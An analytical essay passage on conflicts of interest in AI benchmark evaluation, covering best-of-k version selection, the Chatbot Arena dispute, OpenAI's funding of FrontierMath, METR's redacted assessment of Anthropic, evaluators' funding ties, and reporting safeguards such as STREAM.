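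The episode also shows that outsiders had little independence under this arrangement, because even when they ran the model themselves, they relied on OpenAI to grade its work. OpenAI has since stopped accepting grading requests, according to EvalScope. Testers can use the public rubrics and professional deliverables with any grader, but their results don't count as official GDPval scores.

### Testing many versions and reporting the best

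A score on 220 tasks depends partly on luck, and a developer that tests several versions of a model can keep the one that scores highest. Suppose it tests ten versions on 220 tasks, with one verdict per task, and each version would match professionals on half of all possible tasks. By the earlier formula, each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the highest-scoring version would get about 55.2% on average. The developer would have measured that score, but it would be about five points above that version's true rate.

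More generally:

average excess = standard error × e(k) × √(1 − r)

Here k is the number of versions, e(k) is the average maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, and r is the correlation between the versions' scores. Versions that take the same 220 tasks have correlated scores because an easy set of tasks raises all of them. Choosing the best version therefore exploits only the luck that the versions don't share.

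| Versions tested | Excess, independent scores | Excess, correlation of 0.5 | Excess, GDPval's nine verdicts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 points | 1.3 points | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 4.5 |

The last column uses the standard error of about two points estimated earlier for GDPval's design and treats the scores as independent.

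The expense of expert grading discourages developers from grading many versions of a model and choosing the best. Grading ten versions with one verdict per task would take 2,200 hours, or $198,000 at $90 an hour. Under GDPval's full design, grading ten versions would cost ten times as much per task set as grading one. A cheap model grader removes this obstacle. A developer can reasonably use one to choose a version, then have experts grade new work from that version. The experts' score won't reflect luck in the first round, provided the developer reports it whatever it is.

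Patwardhan and colleagues averaged three samples from each model in their main results, so they couldn't have reported only the best of the three. But readers can't tell from this how many versions of a model a developer tried beforehand.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of private testing comes from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public, not experts, cast the votes. Singh and colleagues examined 2 million comparisons and found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of their models under anonymous names. Meta tested 27 for the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, plus 16 for a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten. A developer could see the results privately and put only its preferred version on the public leaderboard.

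To show that luck alone could help, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. They disclosed this and said the study grew out of their experience submitting models. Their interest is a reason to check the paper's claims, and one claim is doubtful because the paper gives the gain in its simulation as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

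LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, rejects these figures in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says the researchers chose the amount of variation in the simulation arbitrarily, so the simulation is not evidence about the real effect. LMArena estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it fades as new votes arrive. It also says any developer may test several versions and that it published its policy in March 2024. It points out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error.

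LMArena is probably right about the size of the effect when the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents and no ties, the standard error is about 6.3 points, so the best of 50 identical versions would gain about 14 points. That is close to LMArena's figure and would raise a 50% win rate to only about 52%. The five-point excess in the GDPval example equals about 36 Arena points, because chance affects a score based on 220 tasks much more than one based on 3,000 votes.

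LMArena's point that the margins of error overlap is a weaker reply. The 17-point difference between the identical copies was ordinary noise, as LMArena says, but a developer exploits that noise when it keeps the higher score.

The two sides disagree more deeply about versions that really differ. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That holds if people can use the version that wins votes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts how Meta submitted an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversational style, that differed substantially from the model it released. The score could accurately measure the experimental version and still mislead people who downloaded the released one.

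The leaderboard's rules have since become clearer. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still lets a developer test several versions of a model privately, and Arena still shares the results privately. If the developer later releases one of those versions, its score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that gives Arena's users early access to a model must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released version differs.

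Arena can correct a lucky score by collecting more votes, which are cheap because the public supplies them. This is harder for a benchmark that needs new verdicts from experts in 44 occupations.

### Deciding what to publish

A developer can report only accurate scores and still give a misleading picture by choosing which tests to report. CAISI (2026) found this when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On a suite that CAISI had committed to in advance, which included private tests, it looked about eight months behind. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, so the gap is unlikely to be due to a fault in how CAISI ran the model.

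CAISI is part of the US government, which has its own interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has a political agenda. It also reports that an independent index shows a roughly constant gap between the two countries, whereas CAISI's chart shows a widening one. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't choose them after seeing DeepSeek's results, but they could still happen to favour one side.

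A developer can also stop reporting a benchmark. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was abandoning a coding test it had introduced in 2024 because the test was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the problems or answers in training. It recommended another test instead. Contamination is a good reason to drop a test, and publishing the reason lets others check it. When a developer drops a benchmark without explanation, readers can't tell whether the score was bad.

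The developer also chooses the form of the score. In the official GDPval result for GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, counting ties raised the score from 31.9% to 34.6%. A win rate also treats all losses alike. Among the experts' ratings of GPT-5's losing deliverables, about 29% were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% were "catastrophic", a category for work such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. A client might care more about that 3% than about several points of win rate. OpenAI published the figure, but not in the headline result.

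### Comparing developers' scores with reruns

If developers' choices usually inflate scores, independent reruns should tend to produce lower ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says reruns often score substantially lower, but it relies on research from 2024, and the newer evidence is mixed.

| Result | Original figure | Rerun | Likely reason for any difference |
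|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low effort, on GDPval | 34.6% | 47.3% | Model grader and different tools |
| Dream-7B on HumanEval, a coding test | 57.9% | 44.5% | Different settings for generating and processing answers |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond | Developer's score | Reproduced | None |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro overall | About 2 months behind | About 8 months behind | Different choice of tests |
| GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026 | Developer's scores | Reproduced | None |

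The Dream-7B result comes from *dQwen3.5* (2026), which reran the rival models in its comparison. Across 18 scores, the median difference from the published figure was only about two points, and some reruns scored higher, but two coding scores differed by about 13 points. The researchers used one fixed setup for every model instead of each developer's recommended one, which makes the comparison more uniform but may put some models at a disadvantage. They also had an interest in the outcome, because the comparison included their own model.

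CAISI reproduced Z.ai's science and mathematics scores for GLM-5.2, but not its broader claim that the model's coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, CAISI measured 41.7% for GLM-5.2 and 60.7% for Opus 4.8. It found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. In these cases, developers' individual scores held up fairly well, but their broader claims did less well on tests they hadn't chosen.

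Such comparisons are rarely possible. In a much larger survey, *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5%.

That figure can't show that developers inflate their scores, because it gives the size of the disagreements but not their direction, and the 5% threshold makes no allowance for chance. Reuel and colleagues do find that developers document their tests less fully than outsiders do. For 180 combinations that both had reported, outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and developers filled in none. Without those settings, it is hard to find out why a rerun disagrees with a developer's score.

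Developers also copy scores from each other. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights. Only eight reran the competing models under one setup, and 22 copied some or all of the competing scores from other reports. Copying can be harmless if the report gives the source of each number. *Rufus-Air* (2026) does this for every copied score and warns readers that the models weren't tested under a common setup.

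By this standard, OpenAI did well with GDPval. It ran its competitors' models itself, put the results through the same blinded grading, and described at least some of the settings. But none of the reruns in the table used new expert graders, so they can't show whether another panel would confirm GDPval's results.

### When a competitor comes first

OpenAI published a ranking with Claude Opus 4.1 at the top, and this is the best-known evidence for GDPval's credibility. People usually trust a statement more when it goes against the speaker's interest. Such a result can shift a reader's opinion of whether the evaluation was fair, but it doesn't settle the question. As an invented example, suppose a fair evaluation would have put a competitor first half the time, and one slanted towards OpenAI would have done so a fifth of the time. Seeing a competitor in first place then multiplies the odds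 that the evaluation was fair by 2.5, so a reader who started at 50% should move to about 71%.

The ranking rules out a bias large enough to reverse the order, but not a modest one. Claude scored 47.6% and GPT-5 about 39%, so Claude would have stayed first even if the evaluation had added eight points to GPT-5's score.

Claude's first place also provides little evidence about whether all the AI scores are too high or too low. OpenAI benefits when people believe that AI can do professional work, whoever made the model, and a high score for Claude supports that belief too. The paper also reported that OpenAI's models had improved steadily, from a win rate of 12.5% for GPT-4o to about 39% for GPT-5, and that GPT-5 was particularly accurate. These results suited OpenAI, so coming second may not have harmed the company much.

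Later GDPval scores need their own evidence of fairness, even if OpenAI evaluated GPT-5 fairly in 2025. OpenAI was introducing the benchmark that September, and a surprising winner helped make it believable. When OpenAI announces a new model, it is selling that model, and it can see the score before deciding how prominently to show it. By then its staff have also read thousands of graders' comments and know which mistakes lose points. They may use better prompts, different graders or more computing time.

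The 220 released tasks and the list of limitations are more durable evidence, because outsiders can keep using them. An expert can judge years later whether a task was fair. But the tasks show only what OpenAI asked the models to do. To check a new model's score, outsiders also need the model's deliverables and the graders' verdicts on them.

### Why developers test their own models

One good reason for developers to run these evaluations, despite the conflict of interest, is that they can test a model before anyone else has it and fix what they find. Customers would have noticed GPT-5's black squares, and expert grading helped OpenAI discover how much such errors mattered. Publishing results at launch also gives buyers information when interest is greatest. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) covered GDPval on the day it appeared. By contrast, CAISI's assessment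 of GLM-5.2 came 22 days after the model's release. That is quick for an outside evaluation, and CAISI didn't have to wait for experts to grade deliverables.

Developers also know how to get good work out of their models. A tester who uses the wrong prompt may report a weakness that users would never see. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, software and computing limits. A careless outside test may measure what a model can do at its best less accurately than a careful internal one.

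Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes hiring experts to write and grade tasks as prohibitively expensive for anyone without funds on OpenAI's scale. Grading the original seven models, estimated earlier at $1.2 million, would be hard for a university department to justify but is a small expense for a leading AI developer. If OpenAI hadn't paid for GDPval, there would probably be no expert-graded benchmark covering those 44 occupations.

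Knowing a model well helps a developer write its prompts, and early access helps it produce the deliverables before launch, but neither advantage qualifies it to choose the graders or decide which scores to publish. A developer that pays for the evaluation doesn't have to do those jobs either, since it can fund someone else to do them.

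## Having an outside body evaluate on the developer's money or access

A developer that gives its evaluation to an outside body no longer chooses the graders or decides alone which scores to publish, unless the contract lets it. But the outside body may still depend on the developer. It may need the developer's money to build and run the test. It may need access to something only the developer has, such as an unreleased model or internal records. Or it may sell other services to AI developers and want their business in future.

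An outside evaluator can depend on a developer for money, access, or both. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, accepts no money from AI companies, but it can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. The testing company Artificial Analysis can buy access to any public model, but its customers include companies in the industry it ranks. Epoch AI depended on OpenAI for money when it built FrontierMath, and later for access too.

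### OpenAI's money and FrontierMath

Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems, in November 2024. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days to solve. More than 60 mathematicians wrote them, and Epoch kept them unpublished so that models couldn't learn the answers in training. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check, so the grading involved no human judgement that a sponsor could influence. The dispute that followed was about other issues.

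OpenAI had commissioned the FrontierMath problems. After a pilot paid for by the investor Nat Friedman, Epoch AI approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role. It asked for it before the November announcement but received it only ahead of OpenAI's presentation of its new model o3 on 20 December.

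At that presentation, OpenAI said o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch updated its paper the same day, adding a footnote that thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The footnote didn't mention that OpenAI could see the problems. For the previous six weeks, people reading about FrontierMath had good reason to think no AI developer was involved.

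The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch would use them. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained publicly that contributors had not been told about OpenAI's funding. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). But the contract did let Epoch tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and Epoch AI concedes that many were not told even that.

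The secrecy may also have made the benchmark cheaper. Some experts will work for a nonprofit for less than they would charge an AI company, and some would refuse to work for one at all. If contributors don't know who the client is, they can't take that into account when they set their price.

Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to disclose both publicly without waiting to be asked.

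### Epoch's own test of o3

Nobody outside OpenAI could check the 25.2% score at first, because o3 wasn't available to the public until April 2025. Epoch then ran the released model on 290 private problems, and it solved about 10% of them. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) was among the news reports on the discrepancy.

Epoch's possible explanations were that OpenAI had put better software around the model, allowed it more computing per problem, or used a different set of problems. OpenAI's score came from an earlier version of the benchmark with 180 problems, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru.

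The change in problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If o3 had failed every problem that Epoch added later, those 45 would still have given it 15.5% of the 290. Epoch had also moved ten problems into a public sample, but even if all ten were among the 45, the score would have been about 12%. So the computing, the software or the model itself probably differed as well.

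OpenAI said in December that o3's score of 25.2% came from aggressive computing settings. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version of o3 on a different benchmark, said that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products. The 25.2% may therefore have been accurate, but for a system that no customer could buy.

Epoch's contract left it free to test any model and publish the results, and the score it published for OpenAI's model was less than half of OpenAI's own figure. OpenAI's money had bought a delay in disclosure and access to the problems, but apparently no control over what Epoch reported.

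### Whether OpenAI used the problems

OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and could see most of their solutions, while other developers could see neither. No published evidence shows that it trained a model on them. OpenAI had agreed not to, but only verbally, and its researchers later said they hadn't used the data to guide o3's development in any way. Meyer asked the company about this but had received no reply when the article appeared. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, told Fortune that OpenAI should explain whether it had trained "directly or indirectly" on the material.

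Epoch's 10% result is some evidence that OpenAI did not train o3 directly on the problems it had seen. A model needs little computing to repeat a memorised answer, so if o3 had been trained on those problems, the released version should have done well on them even at ordinary settings. This evidence is weaker if the released model was trained differently from the December one.

Indirect use is harder to rule out. A developer that holds the problems can use them to choose between versions of a model without training on the answers. By the formula in the previous section, choosing the highest scorer of ten equally good versions on 180 problems would add about 3.5 points to a score near 25%, if the versions' scores had a correlation of 0.5. That much luck can't raise a score from 2% to 25%. Repeatedly using the problems to decide how to build the model could raise the score more, because those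 gains wouldn't come from luck alone.

The usual check is a *held-out set*, which is a group of test items kept from a developer so that others can see whether its model does as well on material it hasn't seen. Epoch AI's early statements about FrontierMath's held-out set were confusing. Besiroglu said in January 2025 that it already enabled independent checks, while Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said Epoch was still developing it and couldn't vouch for o3's score until it was ready. Epoch then clarified that it was "finalizing" a set of 50 problems. OpenAI would own these too and would receive the questions but not the solutions.

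Withholding only the solutions is a partial safeguard, since a company with capable mathematicians or a strong enough model could work out many of the answers. The held-out set is also small, at 50 problems. If a model solves about 25% of FrontierMath and Epoch compares its score on those 50 with its score on the other 250, the difference has a 95% margin of error of about ±13 points, so a leak that added five or ten points would usually go unnoticed.

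Epoch later extended FrontierMath with Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems that OpenAI also commissioned. Two are public and 48 are private, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In January 2026, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 private problems whose solutions OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 whose solutions Epoch had held out. Leaked solutions should have made the model do better on the first group. The most likely reason it did worse is that the held-out problems happened to be easier, which could have hidden a small benefit from seeing the other solutions. Comparing another developer's model on the same two groups would show how much easier the held-out problems were.

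Errors in the benchmark offer another possible test of whether a model has seen the answers. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, has 338 problems. Epoch AI puts the share of original problems with errors at 42%, which matches the count on systems-analysis.ru of 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, out of 350. A model that solved the problems itself would rarely arrive at the wrong numbers in the old answer key, so one that repeatedly gave them would almost certainly have seen the key.

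The faulty answers affected the scores more than OpenAI's access is known to have. If a third of the answers were wrong, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67%. The errors affected every developer's models and remained in the benchmark for more than a year. Its grading is automatic, so it is only as accurate as the answer key.

Epoch AI still states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Epoch can't share the commissioned problems with others without OpenAI's written permission. So when Google DeepMind wanted a result for its AI co-mathematician in 2026, it engaged Epoch to run the test on a benchmark that belongs largely to OpenAI, a competitor.

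### METR's access to Anthropic

An evaluator that needs no money from a developer may still need the developer's permission to see the relevant records. The fullest recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI doing the research. Only Anthropic had the records needed to answer these questions.

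According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR placed a small team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees, inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and charge for use of their models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

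Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR had the right to disclose that information had been removed and to say whether its findings depended on it. METR could state its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence, showing which items it could and couldn't discuss.

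The evidence that remains supports a weaker conclusion than METR's. Much of it comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. On that index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. From these figures alone, a reader could reasonably believe that progress sped up without being confident that its rate doubled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case. That is plausible, but readers cannot check it.

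It is hard to tell which result Anthropic would have preferred. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome faster progress. But its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down, and a high figure would draw attention to risks. The redactions may have been purely to protect trade secrets, as Anthropic says, but they prevent outsiders from repeating METR's analysis.

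If an outside body graded an unreleased model on work like GDPval's, the developer could let it publish the win-or-tie rate but require it to keep the deliverables and the graders' comments confidential. A reader who doubted the score could not then ask another expert to check the deliverables, such as stage plots or spreadsheets.

### Criticism from an evaluator that needs access

An evaluator may soften its findings to avoid losing access. METR's record gives some reassurance. Alongside its assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about a report Anthropic had released in August. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

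*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August report with a private version that METR had seen. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

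A factor of 1.97 is less than two, so the public wording was not false, but it omitted how close the figure was to two, which readers most needed to know. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's judgement that the public report "understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An evaluator without inside access could not have found this. Anthropic had invited METR in and let it publish the criticism in the same month as Anthropic's planned share sale.

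This was also not the first time. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February report and judged that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access five months after that review, so the criticism hadn't ended METR's role as an evaluator.

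The terms of these reviews have varied. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But a veto makes published reviews less informative as a group, because if a company can block the most damaging ones, the rest will look fair and uncensored, and readers won't know how many are missing. There is no evidence that Anthropic has blocked any.

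Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be one because it has too few people, it has no power that Anthropic can't take away, and its staff are too close to the people they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties to a client would have to step aside.

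METR's November criticism of the August report came after Gyges wrote in September, and it is evidence against the idea that social ties make METR timid. The point about power has held up better. METR could find a public statement misleading and say so, but it couldn't release the data others would need to check that finding, and it couldn't have stayed if Anthropic had withdrawn the invitation.

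### Who pays METR

METR's funding comes mainly from donations by foundations and individuals, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations made by or at the direction of employees of the leading ones. Its policy on employees' donations used to be looser. In an earlier post, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees who weren't senior decision-makers, provided that these donations made up less than half of its funding.

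Free tokens are the exception. METR describes the amount as significant and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer stopped supplying them, METR would have to pay for that other work or do less of it, even work unrelated to that developer. Barnes's post lists free access to models among the incentives METR has to guard against. METR promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove but doesn't put a dollar value on the tokens, so an outsider can't tell whether they are worth more or less than a large donation.

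Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the company's standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part better than almost anyone. Whether it meets the operational part depends on how much of its research would stop without the tokens. The consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic has also engaged as an evaluator, is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but since December 2025 it has had a dedicated business group that helps its clients adopt Claude.

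### Testing customers and potential customers

Epoch AI publishes more than most evaluators about its work for developers. *Funders* lists donations to Epoch of $70,000 or more and describes most of its contracts above $30,000. OpenAI appears three times, for Epoch's development of FrontierMath, a 2026 audit of its data, and software to check answers to a related set of open problems. Google DeepMind also appears three times. xAI hired Epoch for model evaluations in 2025, and Anthropic hired it for a small pilot of a benchmark in 2024.

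Epoch doesn't give the value of these contracts, but it says grants and donations supply most of its income. Its largest donor, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has given about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. With this funding, Epoch could probably afford to lose any one developer as a client. But donors can also have ties to developers. Coefficient Giving's main backer, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

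When choosing partners, Epoch considers whether it will keep full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares so that it will have more money if AI becomes very important. These investments give Epoch a small stake in the industry's success, which it disclosed voluntarily, an unusual step for an evaluator.

AI developers are the main customers of firms that sell expert labour. Scale AI is the clearest case because one of those developers, Meta, also owns part of it. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, without voting rights, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. Four months later, Scale and the Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index. Scale manages the index's manual grading, which covers products from Meta's competitors.

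None of the six systems in the Index's first results came from Meta. The top one was Manus, and in December 2025 Meta announced a deal to buy the company that made it. The grading was over by then, and nothing suggests that the graders knew of any deal. Still, the announcement gave readers of the October ranking a new reason to ask who owned the grader.

Reuters reported in June 2025 that Google, which had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year, was preparing to leave. Google was concerned that Meta, Scale's new owner, might learn about its research, not that Scale would grade its models unfairly. But by the earlier estimate, the experts who grade one model on the Index cost only about $12,000. A firm in Scale's position would therefore risk far more money by offending a large customer than it spends on grading that customer's model.

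The Index has protections against this. Scale shares control of the benchmark, and the audits by Mazeika and colleagues, who come from both organisations, would catch a grader who was too generous to a favoured model. The audits could miss a grader who was too harsh on a competitor, because the team checked only 50 projects for wrongful rejections. Developers and the public can't check the verdicts on the 230 private projects. For its own leaderboards, Scale says that it uses private questions and lists a model only if its developer is encountering them for the first time, in case the developer has recorded the questions.

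Mercor, whose customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, took the opposite approach with APEX-Agents and released all 480 tasks with their rubrics, reference answers and the software for running them (Vidgen et al.). Anyone can repeat the test or dispute a criterion, which strongly protects against favouritism towards a customer but does nothing to prevent developers from training on the tasks. Publishing the tasks may also help Mercor's sales, because a developer that scores badly can see what kind of expert work its models do poorly, and Mercor sells that kind of work.

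Surge AI has sold data to developers for years. In 2021 it helped OpenAI collect GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Surge now also publishes benchmarks, including one in which professional writers judge AI-written prose, and it has attacked Arena's public voting for rewarding confident style over accuracy. The dispute over Llama 4 suggests the criticism has some merit. But Surge sells expert judgement, so its criticism needs support from people who have no commercial interest in it.

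A benchmark supplier might favour one customer, or it might want models in general to score low. Hiding the models' names makes it hard for a grader to favour OpenAI over Google, but it doesn't stop a supplier from picking tasks that every model fails. To check for this, an outsider would need the tasks that the supplier rejected, and neither Scale nor Mercor publishes a full set.

Artificial Analysis earns money from research subscriptions and from private benchmarking for companies, some of which develop AI. It doesn't sell expert labour. Its founders say that nobody can pay to appear on the public website or to change a result there. They also say they test models through accounts that don't identify them, so that a developer can't give them a better version than ordinary customers get. An outsider can verify part of this by buying access to the same model and running the published method.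 This is affordable for GDPval-AA because the judges are models.

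## Choosing safeguards: what evidence supports each one

Few evaluators have no ties to AI developers, so commissioners and readers mostly rely on safeguards that limit the influence of those ties. The table lists seven safeguards, roughly from cheapest to most demanding. The costs are for evaluating one model on GDPval, with 1,980 comparisons that each take an hour and cost $90. The staff times are guesses.

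| Safeguard | What it guards against | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing funding and access | Hidden sponsors, hidden access to the test | A few hours of staff time |
| Publishing an analysis plan | Choosing the best version or score afterwards | A few days of staff time |
| Holding items back | Training or tuning on the test | Little at the start, about $43,000 for 50 new tasks later |
| Releasing outputs and grades | Slanted or careless grading | Little for the developer, $18,000 for outsiders to regrade a tenth |
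| Replicating on a sample | Special prompts, settings or versions, and slanted grading | $18,000 plus computing |
| Having a third party recruit graders | Graders who want to please the developer | The normal $178,000 plus the recruiter's fee |
| Pooling funds and assigning evaluators | Evaluators who compete to be hired | $214,000 with rechecks, plus administration |

### Disclosing funding and access

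A useful disclosure names who paid, who could see the tasks and answers, and who could block or edit the report. Disclosure costs almost nothing, but a contract can forbid it, as Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI did at first. Even with disclosure, a reader who knows that a developer paid for a test can't tell from that how far to discount the score.

Medicine has the most data on how sponsorship relates to results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked well (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies found this, about 64% of the sponsored ones would have. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable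 overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

Researchers had to know who funded each study to make these comparisons, so most sponsors were presumably on record, and the gap existed anyway. Disclosure helps readers interpret a sponsored result, but there is little reason to expect it to remove the bias.

The comparison is observational, so part of the gap could be because companies sponsor trials of products that are more likely to work. Lundh and colleagues still conclude that sponsorship leads to more favourable results. They rate the evidence as moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions.

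The usual checks on a study's methods didn't explain the gap. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they randomised patients, followed them up or selected outcomes to report, and sponsored studies were better blinded. This is a warning about GDPval, which also has fairly good blinding. Blinding protects the verdicts but doesn't affect which tasks, professionals or model settings the developer chose beforehand.

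Sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often, by a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). Similarly, in the AI reruns described earlier, developers' individual scores held up better than their broader claims. In both fields, it therefore makes sense to read the results before the summary.

The size of the medical effect can't be applied to AI. The pooled ratios describe how often results were favourable, and the review couldn't pool the papers that measured how favourable they were, so dividing a model's 39% win rate by 1.27 would be meaningless. A benchmark also ranks many companies' products at once, which makes it harder to say which results favour the sponsor.

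### What STREAM would require of a GDPval report

Disclosure should also cover the people who did the grading. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They consulted 23 experts, including some from AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, each scored as one point, half a point or zero.

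When people grade the answers, a report must at least give the graders' qualifications and any institutional affiliation. Full credit also requires the number of graders and how the tester recruited them. Other criteria cover the grading instructions, blinding, how many people graded each item, how the tester settled disagreements, and how often graders agreed. When a model grades the answers, the report must name the underlying model and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts or another model.

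The original GDPval paper would do well on most of these. It describes the blinding, uses three experts per deliverable and reports their 70.8% agreement. It also names GPT-5 as the basis of its model grader and reports that grader's 65.7% agreement with experts. It is weaker on recruitment because it acknowledges its vendors without naming them, so readers can't find out which other developers those vendors work for.

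McCaslin and colleagues give credit only for information in the same document as the score. A developer announcing a new GDPval result therefore couldn't rely on the 2025 paper and would have to describe the experts who graded the new model, report how often they agreed, and say whether the version tested was the one it released. This requirement is probably the most valuable part of the standard for GDPval, because the graders and settings can change while the benchmark's name stays the same.

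STREAM rates the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can score well if the report describes it fully. A developer that didn't validate its model grader can even get full credit on that criterion by briefly explaining why. The criterion for human graders doesn't require developers to report pay, though the sample answer mentions that the graders were paid and had no ongoing conflicts of interest.

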